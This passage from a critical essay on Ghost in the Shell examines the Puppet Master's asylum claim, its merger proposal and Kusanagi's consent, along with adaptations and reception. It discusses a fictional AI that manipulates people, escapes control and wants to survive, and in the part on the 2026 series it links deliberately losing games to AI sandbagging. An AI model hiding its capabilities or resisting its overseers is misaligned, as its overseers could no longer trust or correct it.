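Tennessee's governor signed SB 837, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), but Rost still listed the state's bill as pending in June. In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with explicit bans, which would be consistent with the signing if Tennessee is the fourth.

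Some of these measures go beyond personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and Rost quotes a clause denying them consciousness, self-awareness "or similar traits of living beings". Under such a law, an official could dismiss the Puppet Master's claim to be a sentient life form without examining it. But a state law would not bind the federal officials who decide American asylum cases.

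Other bills are only partly about AI. Missouri's *HB 2286* would deny personhood to AI along with land, weather, plants and animals. Washington's version followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. Ohio's sponsor said he was confident that AI would never have inner experience because humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

Rost mainly criticizes the laws for having no expiry date or procedure for reviewing new evidence. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that a major scientific report trigger a review. Britain did something similar for animals by setting up a committee to advise Parliament on their sentience. The worry about companies escaping blame is reasonable, but legislators could make companies pay for the harm their systems cause without declaring that no AI will ever be conscious.

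## The proposal to merge with Kusanagi

By the time Kusanagi reaches the Puppet Master, neither has a working body. She has torn hers apart trying to wrench open the hatch of the tank guarding the Puppet Master, in a scene that Oshii told Asahara represents the whole film. Batou lays what is left of her beside the Puppet Master's torso and connects the two by cable so that she can dive into its mind. The Puppet Master, which insisted in the laboratory that it was a life form, now admits to her that it is an incomplete one and says that she can help.

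### The argument from reproduction and death

The Puppet Master's case for a merger, in the dub that Scraps from the Loft transcribes, comes down to five steps:

1. Living things reproduce and die.
2. The Puppet Master can do neither, so it is incomplete.
3. Copying itself would not help, because copies bring no variety and a single virus could destroy them all.
4. Merging with Kusanagi would give it varied offspring and a death.
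5. The two of them should therefore merge.

The premise that living things reproduce is true of species but not of every individual. A mule is alive although it usually cannot breed, and Kusanagi says that she cannot bear children either. If that made a being incomplete, she would be no more complete than the Puppet Master. The Puppet Master could reply that her species will carry on without her, whereas it is the only one of its kind. That is a good reason to want offspring, but it doesn't show that the Puppet Master is less alive without them.

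The Puppet Master's claim that it cannot die seems to contradict what it told the officials, that acquiring a body had made it mortal. The subtitles Lozano-Méndez quotes help reconcile the two statements. In them, the Puppet Master says that a dying organism loses all its data, "leaving behind only its genes and its offspring". The Puppet Master could already be destroyed by a bullet, but it would leave no descendants, and it wants a death that makes way for them.

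### Why copies are not enough

Kusanagi asks the Puppet Master why it doesn't copy itself, and it answers that a single virus could destroy all the copies because they would be identical. She already avoids that kind of uniformity in her team. "Overspecialize and you breed in weakness," she tells Togusa earlier in the film.

The principle holds up when quantified. In the illustration below, an attack has a hypothetical 10% chance of defeating any one design.

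| Illustration: what the attack faces | Chance that it destroys everything |
|---|---|
| A thousand identical copies | 0.1 |
| Three independent designs | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Three related designs that share a flaw | About 0.05 |

Making a thousand identical copies doesn't lower the risk, because they share the same weaknesses and an attack that defeats one defeats them all. An attack has to succeed three separate times to destroy three independent designs. The risk for related designs falls in between. If an inherited flaw accounts for half of each one's risk, as the last row assumes, the chance of losing all three is fifty times higher than for independent designs. The Puppet Master's offspring would therefore have to differ in their weaknesses, not only in their appearance or opinions.

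Copies do protect against other dangers. A copy on a computer in another city would survive the snipers who are about to fire. The Puppet Master doesn't mention making one, perhaps because Section 6's barriers prevent it.

### Why a human partner, and why death?

Even if variety is worth having, merging with a human is a strange way to get it. Kusanagi brought variety to her team by hiring Togusa. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but random mutations still make their descendants differ. The Puppet Master could presumably alter its copies at random and keep the ones that worked.

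Copies may even diverge on their own. In *Stand Alone Complex*, small AI tanks called Tachikomas share all their memories but develop separate personalities. In a discussion with Oshii, published as Fujimura's *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time* (2026), the series' director, Kenji Kamiyama, attributes this to their separate bodies.

The merger also reduces variety at first. Before it, there are two different minds, and an attack with an independent 10% chance of destroying each would destroy both only 1% of the time. Afterwards there is one mind, and if it is as vulnerable as each of its parents was, the same attack would destroy it 10% of the time. The benefit depends entirely on the offspring the new being is supposed to release into the net. The film ends before any appear, although the sequel manga has some.

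Silvio (1999), in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell*, points out that these parents become a new person more than they produce one. Human parents normally survive the arrival of a child. The merger is more like an egg and a sperm, which stop existing separately when they form a single cell that can then divide. On this comparison, the scene shows conception, and the reproduction that the Puppet Master wants has yet to happen.

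Lozano-Méndez objects that the film never explains how the process could be truly unpredictable if it uses a limited number of procedures and options. The film does leave out the mechanism, but a limited set of options can still produce great variety, as DNA does with four chemical letters.

A human mind could offer variety that altered copies would lack. Kusanagi's brain is the product of evolution, so it probably has different weaknesses from a program that Section 6 wrote. But the Puppet Master doesn't give this reason when Kusanagi asks, twice, why it chose her. It says that they are alike, "mirror images of one another's psyche", which is an odd reason to choose a partner who is supposed to provide variety. It may mean that parents must be similar enough to combine and different enough to make combining worthwhile. Kusanagi and the Puppet Master have the same doubts about what they are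 but came into existence in very different ways.

The need for death is harder to defend. Parents and children can live side by side for decades, and keeping an old version of a program adds variety. The Puppet Master says cells die and regenerate so that life can avoid "the weaknesses of an unchanging system", but that is a reason to produce new forms, not to get rid of the old ones. A better argument, which nobody in the film makes, would be that networks have limited room and an immortal program might crowd out its own descendants.

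In Fujimura's *The Spiritual Dimension of 'Ghost in the Shell'* (2026), the scholar of religion Akira Masaki suggests a Buddhist reading. He compares moving between artificial bodies to reincarnation, and the merger to liberation from the cycle of rebirth. This reading suits Kusanagi, who feels trapped, better than the Puppet Master, which is asking to join the cycle of birth and death.

### What Kusanagi is offered

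Most of the Puppet Master's argument concerns its own needs, and Kusanagi notices. "It sounds like you'll get the better part of this bargain," she says. The Puppet Master replies that she would understand better if she knew its capabilities, but it doesn't list them. It says it is connected to a vast network beyond her experience, which it compares to staring at the sun for humans. It also promises her offspring of a kind and an end to the limits on both of them.

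Kusanagi is unhappy with her limits even before the Puppet Master proposes the merger. On the boat, she tells Batou that she feels confined and can expand herself only "within boundaries". She also says she imagines becoming someone else as she floats towards the surface after a dive, which Batou thinks is probably an effect of decompression.

Kusanagi's doubts about her ghost also make the offer more attractive. After seeing the Puppet Master's body, she asks Batou why being human would matter if a cyberbrain could generate a soul by itself. She has less to lose than most people because she is unsure of her own self and her body belongs to the state.

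The Puppet Master even says that neither of them has anything to lose. This is hard to reconcile with its answer when Kusanagi asks for a guarantee that she can still be herself. It replies, "There isn't one," asks why she would want one, and tells her, "Your effort to remain what you are is what limits you."

The Puppet Master is at least honest about the risk. But when Kusanagi asks whether she will survive the merger, it tells her that change is good, which confuses changing with ceasing to exist. She could leave Section 9, take up new interests and become a very different person over twenty years, and she would still exist.

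### Does she consent?

Lozano-Méndez writes that Kusanagi agrees willingly. DeLoach (2025), in *Thirty Years Later*, compares her consent to Mary's in the Gospel of Luke, when the angel Gabriel tells Mary she will have a son. Mary replies, "May it be done to me according to your word," but Kusanagi never says yes. Her last line before the merger is a question about why the Puppet Master picked her. It answers that it is time "to become a part of all things", and she sees an angel descending among falling feathers. She has not refused, but she may still be deciding.

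Even if Kusanagi had said yes aloud, her consent would be doubtful under the circumstances. The Puppet Master takes control of her voice soon after she enters its mind. Nguyen (2017) describes in *Wired* how her voice then comes out of its body and its voice out of hers. Batou, the one person who could have stopped the merger, had promised to disconnect her if she went in too far. But he loses the sound on his monitor, so he can no longer hear her replies and doesn't know about the proposal.

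The Puppet Master also knows far more about Kusanagi than she knows about it. It has watched her through the networks she used and says it has "invested so much time" in reaching her. It spoke through her on the boat moments after she complained of being confined, so it had probably been listening. Its remark about what limits her reads like a reply to that complaint. Friends also use what they know about a person to persuade her, but she usually knows they were listening when she told them.

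The Puppet Master can change what people want. The refuse collector thought he was acting for his own reasons, and Kusanagi might feel just as sure of hers even if it had tampered with her. A colleague says she has been acting strangely since the Puppet Master case began. The best evidence that it has not tampered with her is that she keeps arguing. If it could have made her want the merger, it would have had little need to explain cell death or admit that it could guarantee nothing.

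The snipers put Kusanagi under another kind of pressure. They have orders to destroy Project 2501 first and her second. Her pilot has told her that three unidentified helicopters are on their way, but she doesn't know that she is a target. If the Puppet Master jammed the snipers' equipment, it knew of the danger and did not warn her. But the jamming also gave her time to ask more questions. The threat came from Section 6, so refusing the merger would not have made her any safer.

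Kusanagi chose to dive into the Puppet Master's mind, and she attacked a tank to get the chance. She probably wanted the merger too, given what she had told Batou about becoming someone else. But no hospital would accept consent like this for an irreversible operation. The new being's contentment afterwards doesn't prove that Kusanagi's consent was valid either, because the Puppet Master is part of that being and had wanted the merger all along.

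### Who wakes up in the safe house

When the new being wakes in a child's body, Batou assumes that Kusanagi has survived and asks whether the Puppet Master is still "with" her and will always be part of her. The being replies that it is neither Kusanagi nor the program called the Puppet Master.

The most consistent view is that the new being is neither Kusanagi nor the Puppet Master, and that both of them ended when they merged. If having Kusanagi's memories makes the new being Kusanagi, then having the Puppet Master's memories would also make it the Puppet Master. But they were two different individuals, and one being cannot be identical to both. Calling it Kusanagi because it has her brain would arbitrarily favour the half that Batou loves.

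If neither survives the merger, the Puppet Master gets the death it asked for, but Kusanagi also dies, without having asked to. Much of what she cared about may still continue, since the new being remembers the night on the boat, trusts Batou and suggests a way for them to recognise each other. Whether that is enough depends on whether she wanted to survive herself or only wanted these things to continue, which she never had time to say.

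The translations differ on how much the merger would change Kusanagi and the Puppet Master. In the dub, the Puppet Master proposes "a new and unique entity". In the subtitles that Lozano-Méndez quotes, it says they will both be "slightly changed" and nobody should be able to tell them apart afterwards. Kusanagi might reasonably accept a slight change but refuse to be replaced by a new entity.

Lozano-Méndez also doubts that the merger could happen in a fraction of a second and that the result could fit inside a supposedly organic brain. If only part of the Puppet Master fit, the new being might be mostly Kusanagi. Oshii told Kamiyama that he deliberately left open whether the Puppet Master was alive. He added that the merged pair might survive as a meme in the network, but that there was "no guarantee" that the original Kusanagi existed there.

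### 1 Corinthians 13 and the wedding song

The new being explains itself to Batou with a passage from the Bible. On the boat, the Puppet Master had used Kusanagi's voice to quote part of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, "What we see now is like a dim image in a mirror." The verse continues, "then we shall see face to face". /Film's *Ghost In The Shell Ending Explained* notes that the title of Philip K. Dick's novel *A Scanner Darkly* also comes from this verse, in the older English wording "through a glass, darkly".

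In the safe house, the new being reminds Batou of "the words I spoke in another voice". The phrase is accurate because the Puppet Master spoke those words through Kusanagi's mouth, and the being can now say "I" for both. It then adds, in a little girl's voice, the Bible verse that comes just before those words, in which Paul says that he spoke, felt and thought as a child until he grew up: "Now that I am a man, I have no more use for childish ways."

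The verse about the mirror suits the merger because Kusanagi had seen only traces of the Puppet Master, in its victims and in a broken body, and now she knows it from the inside. The film leaves out the end of the verse, where Paul hopes to know as fully as he is known. That part would have suited her even better, since the Puppet Master had known her for a long time without her being aware of it.

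The verse about childhood fits less well. A child and the adult it becomes are the same person, so if Kusanagi has grown up, she has survived. But the being says it is no longer the Major, and moments later it calls itself a "newborn". It describes the merger as both growing up and being born, which are different events.

DeLoach identifies the angel with Gabriel, who has come to announce a birth. Earlier, the tank's guns riddle a carving of an evolutionary tree with humans at the top, which DeLoach reads as a sign that the next step in evolution will be a sudden leap. Lozano-Méndez also connects the angel with the Annunciation, as well as with hybrid creatures and escape from worldly limits. Oshii once considered transferring to a Christian seminary, but he said in an interview that DeLoach quotes that he was most interested in "the phenomena created by religion". Viewers can therefore take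 the religious imagery as a sign that something momentous is happening, but it is poor evidence that Oshii thinks the merger is holy or that Kusanagi was right to accept it.

Paul's chapter is mainly about love, and couples often choose it for weddings. The film's score also contains a wedding song. The composer, Kenji Kawai, wrote the words himself in an old form of Japanese after looking through ancient texts in a library, according to English, who interviewed him for *The Murmuring of the Future*. In the song, the singer's dancing enchants a beautiful woman and makes the moon resound. The lyrics continue, "Proposing marriage, the god shall descend", and end with the night clearing and a "chimera bird" singing.

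The song plays over the opening credits, while machines assemble Kusanagi's body, and returns just after the Puppet Master speaks through her on the boat, before she knows that it will propose anything. The line about a descending god foreshadows the angel. A chimera is a creature made from parts of different animals, which makes it a good emblem for the being that wakes in the safe house.

Kawai first approached a Bulgarian women's choir, which declined because it performed only folk music, so he turned to Japanese folk singers instead. In Otobe's *How Kazuhiro Wakabayashi created the 'sound' of "Ghost in the Shell"* (2024), the audio director Kazuhiro Wakabayashi recalls that he, Oshii and Kawai discussed the song every night for two weeks before settling on the approach.

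Nguyen summarises a darker comparison by the scholar Christopher Bolton, who likens the merger to a love suicide in Japanese puppet theatre. In Chikamatsu Monzaemon's *The Love Suicides at Sonezaki*, a courtesan and a merchant's employee die together because they cannot be together in life, and hope to be reborn as a single lotus. The comparison fits the scene's mixture of marriage, death and rebirth, but Chikamatsu's lovers choose to die for each other, while Kusanagi has only just met the Puppet Master and asks what will happen if she dies.

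### An escape without permission

The proposal changes the meaning of the asylum request. The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that it tried to stay at Section 9 of its own free will and had been trying to reach her. It may therefore have requested asylum mainly to stay near her until her planned dive, when she would have heard the proposal with technicians present and without snipers outside.

The merger gives the Puppet Master the escape it failed to get by requesting asylum. Section 6's snipers leave when Section 9's helicopters approach, without confirming that Kusanagi is dead. The merged mind survives only because Batou shielded Kusanagi's head, so even this escape depends on someone else's protection. Silvio adds that the merged mind's black-market body is outside Section 9's control. In the manga, Kusanagi has fled the state before the merger, but in the film the merger frees her and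 the Puppet Master at the same time.

Asylum would have let the Puppet Master live openly under a state's protection. The merger protects it only while Section 6 thinks it is dead, and no government has accepted that it is a person or that Section 6 wronged it. If officials discovered the merged mind in the child's body, they would have the same reasons to hunt it as before.

Batou tells the new being it can stay as long as it likes. This is one of Wakabayashi's favourite lines, because it shows what Batou feels for Kusanagi. The being thanks him but says it is leaving, and he offers it a car. When he starts to tell it the door code, it correctly guesses that the code is 2501. It suggests they use the number as a private password when they meet again.

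## How later versions changed the character

The manga and the film both end with a merged mind in a borrowed body, without papers or a state's protection. Shirow was the first to imagine what such a mind might do next, in his sequel *Man-Machine Interface*, which he serialised until 1997 and Kodansha published as a book in 2001.

### The descendants in *Man-Machine Interface*

Most of the book takes place on 6 March 2035, about four and a half years after the merger. Its heroine, Motoko Aramaki, is one of several beings descended from Kusanagi and the Puppet Master, and she runs security for Poseidon Industrial, a huge conglomerate. When somebody attacks a Poseidon farm where pigs grow organs for human patients, she investigates by moving her mind through a series of remote-controlled bodies.

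The Puppet Master told Kusanagi that it wanted varied offspring, and here it has them. They have their own names and plans, and they sometimes get in each other's way.

Motoko Aramaki does not need to ask for asylum. She has a surname, an employer and expensive hardware, and the people she deals with treat her as a cyborg woman. She manages without the recognition the Puppet Master argued for by keeping quiet about where she came from. But if her employers learned that one of her parents was a government program, no ruling or precedent would protect her, and the Foreign Ministry might even claim to own part of her.

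### *Innocence* and the woman's voice of 2008

In Oshii's own sequel, *Innocence* (2004), the merged mind is more isolated. Kusanagi is officially missing, and the government still wants to find her because she knows secrets about Project 2501. She returns once, loading part of herself into a factory-made robot body to help Batou in a fight, and then leaves again.

In 2008 Oshii released *Ghost in the Shell 2.0*, a revision of the first film with new computer graphics and a re-recorded soundtrack. In the 1995 Japanese version, Iemasa Kayumi had voiced the Puppet Master, whose deep male voice came out of a female torso. Oshii replaced him with Yoshiko Sakakibara, an actress who had worked on *Innocence* and his *Patlabor* films.

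The original mismatch between voice and body kept reminding viewers that the speaker was not the body on the floor. Sakakibara's voice suits the body, so it is easier to forget that a program is speaking. This may make listeners more willing to hear the Puppet Master's arguments, though the arguments are no stronger. The merger also sounds less like a wedding between a man and a woman and more like the meeting of "mirror images" that the Puppet Master describes. The change probably weakens the scene where the Puppet Master and Kusanagi swap voices during the dive, because the swap is much harder to miss if one of the voices is a man's.

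### Kuze in the 2017 film

In Rupert Sanders's live-action film, the hacker is a human named Kuze rather than a program that wants to be a person. Hanka Robotics abducted him and used him in an experiment to put human brains into artificial bodies. Ninety-eight test subjects died before the company succeeded with Major Mira Killian, played by Scarlett Johansson, and it gave her false memories of how she lost her parents.

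According to Mind Matters' review *Ghost in the Shell, Part 2*, this is where the plots of the 1995 and 2017 films separate. In the 1995 film, a mind comes into existence in the network, whereas in the 2017 film, Kuze hides in a network he built by wiring captured people's brains together. The reviewer finds it unclear what this network is. The 2017 film keeps the secret project but changes its number to 2571.

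Kuze treats his victims at least as badly as the Puppet Master does. He takes over a sanitation worker who believes he has a daughter, speaks through him to the police and then makes him kill himself. Yet Kuze's complaint is much easier to accept than the Puppet Master's. Everybody agrees that a kidnapped human has been wronged, so Kuze doesn't need to define life or prove that he has a ghost. The new plot leaves out the difficult question from 1995, which was whether anyone could wrong a mind that began as government software.

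The writers also reversed the ending of the 1995 film, in which Kusanagi gives up her old self. Kuze asks Killian to leave the world with him, and she refuses. She learns that she was once a Japanese woman called Motoko Kusanagi, finds her mother and goes back to work for Section 9.

The 2017 film takes the name Kuze from the second season of *Stand Alone Complex*, where Kuze leads refugees living in Japan. No character in the film seeks asylum.

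Most of the public argument was about whether casting Johansson as a character who turns out to be Japanese was whitewashing. Oshii said the accusation had no basis. Kyle Davies, Paramount's head of domestic distribution, thought the controversy had hurt the reviews. Critics praised the film's look but complained about its plot and thin characters, and Rotten Tomatoes counts 42% of 300 reviews as favourable.

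### The makers of the 2026 series

Science Saru's 2026 television series restores the program and its request for asylum. The scripts are by Toh EnJoe, a novelist who trained as a physicist. In his 2024 novel *Code Buddha*, a program also makes a large claim about itself. It declares that it is the Buddha and starts to preach.

Mokochan was directing a series for the first time. According to CGWORLD's *【全3回・第1回】『攻殻機動隊 THE GHOST IN THE SHELL』モコちゃん監督が語る、原作をアニメへ「翻訳」する挑戦* (2026), an interview about "translating" the manga into anime, Mokochan chose to present what is interesting in Shirow's work without imposing a personal interpretation. Mokochan told the Japanese site Cho-Animedia that the manga's side branches support its main story, and that removing them, or even the margin notes, would have left something no longer based on the manga.

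The series covers the whole first book in ten episodes, including the trial and faked death that Oshii and Itō left out. It replaces several of the manga's real countries with invented ones, so the manga's Americans who work with Section 6 come from the "MAG Union" instead.

In the first episode, a corrupt trade representative grants asylum to the only witness who could incriminate him, which puts the witness beyond Aramaki's reach. So when a broken body asks for asylum in episode 7, viewers have already seen an official use it to cover up a crime.

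That episode follows the manga closely. When Section 9 catches up with the agents who have stolen the body, the agents set off a bomb that damages it beyond repair. Kusanagi's dive into its dying mind, shown in abstract images, baffled viewers. In Cho-Animedia's round-up of reactions to episode 8 (2026), one viewer wondered whether this was the truth of the universe, and another reassured people that it was normal not to understand it.

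### The new scenes of Project 2501's origin

Episode 8 departs from the manga to show where the program came from. The scenes begin in May 2025 in a laboratory at Neutron, the company that Ishikawa, in the film, connects with the project. A technician shows the program the word "HELLO", and it replies in writing that it is Project 2501, misplacing a capital letter. The technicians laugh and write back that it has passed the first program. It thanks them aloud, which startles them.

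The program quickly learns board games and improves by playing against copies of itself. It can soon go easy on its human opponents, which the people in the laboratory see as humanlike behaviour, and a technician pretends to be annoyed.

They may be right, since adults do the same when they play with children. But a program that can play badly on purpose can also hide how good it is, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Shirow had joked the year before that a conscious AI might pretend to be incompetent until it no longer needed humans. The technicians couldn't tell from a single lost game which of these the program was doing.

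The games against its own copies are also relevant to the merger, because the Puppet Master later rejects copying itself on the grounds that copies share their weaknesses. Real programs that learn by playing against themselves have had the same problem. In 2023 an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program by using a weakness that another program had found. The Go program's training against itself had not exposed that weakness.

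The games don't impress Nakamura. Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 8* (2026), a review on an anime blog, quotes his complaint: "I don't recall hiring you to create a world champion board game player." He sets the program to work on the attack that opens the Puppet Master case. In the film, Ishikawa only guesses that the ministry was behind this attack. In the series, Section 6 orders the program to attack Gavel's envoy and frame the exiled colonel (here spelled "Malles").

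The table compares the film with the series on other points that affect the program's claim.

| | 1995 film | 2026 series |
|---|---|---|
| The program's early life | It tells Kusanagi in a sentence that it became aware | Kusanagi sees it in the laboratory and at work |
| What Section 6 plans for it | To isolate it in a body | To remove its personality |
| Kusanagi's first dive into its mind | Ends in the merger | Ends when Batou pulls her out |
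| What happens to Nakamura | His questioning "ends in a draw" | Aramaki has him arrested |
| Kusanagi's answer to the merger | She never says yes | She agrees |

The plan to remove the Puppet Master's personality strengthens its request for asylum. Nakamura sees the removal as a repair that would leave him with a working tool, but for the program it would mean the end of its existence, much like the mindwipe that courts in the manga can impose on human criminals. In the film, the Puppet Master flees confinement and people try to kill it only later, whereas in the series it has reason to fear for its existence before it flees.

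According to Moe Sucks, the program had by then developed a desperate need to preserve itself, which nobody had planned. If so, the objection that it is only "programmed for self-preservation" is wrong, at least in this version. Its makers built something that could learn, and the wish to survive came later, so Nakamura can no longer dismiss its plea as something his staff programmed.

Moe Sucks asks why the makers did not foresee this, then dismisses people who warn about AI as "whackos". The two remarks are hard to reconcile. Nakamura's team gets into trouble because nobody worried early enough about what a learning system might come to want.

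The new scenes leave its guilt as uncertain as before. The program is present in a body when Section 9 raids the colonel's house, and it takes an interest in Kusanagi as soon as it sees her. Moe Sucks raises the question of whether it already had a sense of self by then or was still just an AI. If it could be curious about her for its own reasons, it had at least some wishes of its own while it carried out Section 6's plan and ruined the lives of people such as the refuse collector, who goes back to work knowing that he was never married.

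The whole account may also be unreliable, because the program is known for implanting false memories in people. Kusanagi sees these events during her dive, from the program's point of view, so the account is closer to an asylum seeker's testimony than to an official record. The series gives no sign that the memories are false, and Nakamura's arrest suggests that Aramaki believes at least some of them, but a real asylum officer would want to check them against the laboratory's files.

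Viewers mostly welcomed the scenes. In comments that Cho-Animedia collected, several said the earlier cases finally made sense, and one was surprised that the character got so much attention.

### The quarrel between Kusanagi and Batou

After the dive, Kusanagi and Batou argue about whether the Puppet Master was alive and whether more beings like it would threaten humanity. Nobody at Section 9 has this conversation in the 1995 film, where Aramaki orders Kusanagi to destroy the program if she can't recover it.

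Whether the Puppet Master is alive is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Kusanagi and Batou would have to protect people from its hacking whether or not they decided that it was a living being. Their decision would affect which methods they could use with a clear conscience, because removing the personality of a dangerous machine is maintenance, while doing it to a dangerous person is close to an execution.

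Their quarrel is the closest thing to a hearing the program gets in any of these versions. It comes too late to help, because both of them think the program is dead.

### The merger in episode 10

In the last episode Kusanagi fakes her death, as in the manga, and only her brain is left to hide. Batou carries it to an abandoned laboratory where she keeps a spare body, but mould has ruined the body. When eighteen scavengers break in, he goes to take a body from one of them, and she shuts herself off from the outside to save power.

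Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 10* (2026) connects the search for a body with the Puppet Master's problem. The reviewer argues that Kusanagi's body never belonged to her, and that exchanging it for a better one would be replication, not evolution. The comparison is loose, because a new body would not produce a second Kusanagi, but it explains why she might be ready to listen to the Puppet Master. She has just lost the best equipment the state could give her, and another body of the same kind would only return her to the life she has escaped.

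While she is shut off, a voice tells her it has finally found a channel to her. She recognises the Puppet Master, objects that it no longer exists and asks whether her memory is confused. In the dialogue Cho-Animedia reproduces, it replies that this is not a proper question to ask it, and that the material universe is only a kind of sediment.

In episode 7 the Puppet Master wanted officials to accept that it was alive, but now it declines to confirm even to Kusanagi that it is there. She is a brain without a body, running on low power, and nobody else hears the voice. The plot strongly implies that the Puppet Master is real, but she has less evidence than Section 9 had in the laboratory, where there was at least a ghost line to look at.

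The Puppet Master offers Kusanagi its abilities and processing power, and she agrees to merge. She wakes four days later in a new body, and the government lists her as dead. Aramaki has arrested Nakamura, which brings some justice, but no official ever answers the Puppet Master's request for asylum.

### What the makers and reviewers said about AI

Mokochan's published remarks on AI are mostly about drawing. In an interview with Colbert (2026), *'The Ghost in the Shell' Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True*, the director was asked for the studio's position and said that the manga deals with the mysterious part of human beings, and that the team wanted to show humanity by drawing it by hand. Character designer Shuhei Handa said they preferred hand-drawn art to AI because the main idea is about the human body. Mokochan also confirmed that the team used no generative AI, according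 to GamesRadar+'s *The Ghost in the Shell director confirms no GenAI was used*.

An artist telling a story about a machine that wants acceptance can consistently think that a mind like the Puppet Master's would deserve protection and still not want an image generator to do the drawing. The remarks do show that the makers' interest lies with Kusanagi and what is left of her body.

@DIME's *『攻殻機動隊』シリーズ構成・脚本の円城塔氏が明かす「2026年の今、原作を映像化する意味」* (2026) introduces an interview with EnJoe by crediting the manga with predicting today's generative AI. That is generous, because although Shirow imagined software that can argue fluently about itself, Project 2501 is a spying tool that becomes a person by accident, and nobody in the manga uses it to write letters or draw pictures. EnJoe's laboratory scenes, with their typed greetings and delighted engineers, are much closer to a modern chatbot than anything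 in the original.

In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations* (Colbert 2026), a conversation between two critics, Chris Person contrasts the series with Oshii's "transcendental, almost Catholic interpretation" and finds it closer to a police procedural. That approach suits the Puppet Master's legal claim, because a procedural can show who gave the orders and what happens to them. It suits the merger less well, because viewers are meant to take a voice in a disembodied brain as a revelation.

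Snyder (2026), in *'The Ghost in the Shell' or How Actual Cyberpunk Reminds Us*, is more worried about the AI industry than about minds like the Puppet Master. Snyder objects to data centres, surveillance and the use of people's work without their consent, and reads the series as a parable in which lived experience makes us human. By that test, episode 8 makes a stronger case for the Puppet Master's humanity than the character's speeches do, because it gives the program a first conversation, games that it learned to lose and a woman who caught its attention. Snyder does not, however, apply the test to a machine.

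On 23 October 2026, visitors to a preview event at a Tokyo shop received flyers announcing another *Ghost in the Shell* animation from Science Saru. The press release, which the games site Denfaminicogamer published in full, lists Shirow's manga as the source and gives only a working title. It does not call the project a sequel. If the project continues the story, the obvious next source is *Man-Machine Interface*, in which the Puppet Master's descendants have jobs, because the makers have already used the material in the first book.

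## How critics, scholars and writers on AI have read the story

### Reviews, ticket sales and video

Oshii's film opened in Japan in November 1995 and in the United States the following March. It took about $10 million worldwide and got a reputation as a box-office failure, even though its budget is usually given as ¥330 million, or about $3 million. This may be because cinemas keep much of the ticket money and advertising costs extra.

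The film found its audience on video. In August 1996 it became the first Japanese film to top the video sales chart in the American trade magazine *Billboard*. By 2002 it had sold more than 1.6 million copies, over a million of them in the United States and only about 100,000 in Japan. *Ghost Whispers* (Jones, 2020) quotes an official guidebook that credits this success to timing, since the internet "was finally coming into its own". Many early fans therefore knew the Puppet Master in English, as a "sentient lifeform" that somebody had created, rather than in Japanese, as a life form that arose.

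The American critic Roger Ebert gave the film three stars out of four. He enjoyed its ideas, images and soundtrack but thought it "too complex and murky to reach a large audience", and complained that the story didn't begin to reveal its meaning until the second hour of an 82-minute film. His own summary supports the complaint, because he repeats Nakamura's cover story as fact. He wrote that the Puppet Master once had a real body, and that somebody tricked it into a cyborg and then murdered the old body. The Puppet Master denies this in the same scene where Nakamura says it. If a critic as experienced as Ebert believed Nakamura, other viewers probably did too, and they would have thought that a dead human hacker was asking for asylum.

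Other early reviewers had similar trouble. A reviewer for the *Daily Bruin* (1996), a Los Angeles student newspaper, found the dubbed dialogue too fast and the relationship between Sections 6 and 9 vague. In the *Austin Chronicle*, Joey O'Bryan (1996) called the film a "slick but plodding recycling of tired cyberpunk clichés" and described the Puppet Master only as a mysterious computer criminal.

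The SF Encyclopedia entry is more favourable, but it too criticises the long scenes in which characters explain the plot. The complaint is fair, although the asylum request is one of those scenes, so a viewer who stops listening to the speeches misses the Puppet Master's whole case. The entry also says that the film is obviously influenced by the novelist William Gibson and adds nothing new to cyberpunk, science fiction that sets advanced computing among criminals and powerful corporations.

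*Ghost in the Shell* borrows more than scenery from Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). In Gibson's novel, an AI called Wintermute builds a new personality for a damaged soldier, uses him to recruit a team of criminals, and gets them to free it so that it can merge with another AI. A character mentions that Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship. Shirow's program also manipulates people, escapes its owners and seeks a merger, but it argues with officials about whether it is alive, and it chooses a human partner.

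### Silvio on gender roles

The best-known academic reading, Silvio's, is about gender. It starts from Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), which argues that the cyborg could help people escape fixed categories such as male and female, but could equally become a new way to control people. Silvio argues that the film presents this escape as possible and then undercuts that possibility.

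Silvio calls the film "resistant," but only to prepare for his argument that the resistance fails. His evidence is that Kusanagi is stronger and more capable than her male colleague Togusa, and that the Puppet Master belongs to neither sex. He also points out that the screen shows a naked female torso from the front while Nakamura explains the pronoun "he" in the laboratory. The scholar Joseph Schaub similarly notes that the Puppet Master's male voice and masculine pronouns contradict the blonde woman's body that viewers see.

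Silvio first considers nudity. Kusanagi's camouflage is built into her skin, so she undresses to become invisible, whereas other characters wear camouflage suits. None of the men appears naked. On the boat, the film cuts from Batou staring at Kusanagi to her bare back as she takes off her wetsuit, so viewers see her through his eyes. Silvio compares this with press coverage of the American sprinter Florence Griffith-Joyner, which repeatedly discussed her outfits and made a very strong woman seem conventionally feminine.

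His other evidence comes from the merger, when the Puppet Master tells Kusanagi, in the translation Silvio uses, "you will bear my offspring onto the net itself." Silvio finds this strange, since nobody is going to give birth. He thinks the wording makes Kusanagi a mother and the Puppet Master a father, although it has no sex in the story. The Puppet Master also takes control of her body during the scene, which makes her passive, and she wakes up in the body of a child.

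Silvio's argument about nudity is hard to rebut, because anyone can check which characters undress, but his argument about the merger depends more on the translation. In the Japanese dialogue, the Puppet Master says that the new Kusanagi will release its variants into the net, and the verb is *nagasu*, to let something flow. It compares this to the way humans leave their genes behind, so the line is still about reproduction, but the English "bear" suggests pregnancy and *nagasu* does not. Silvio says he is studying the translated film as part of American popular culture, so his reading is good evidence of what the film suggested to American audiences and weaker evidence of what Itō wrote.

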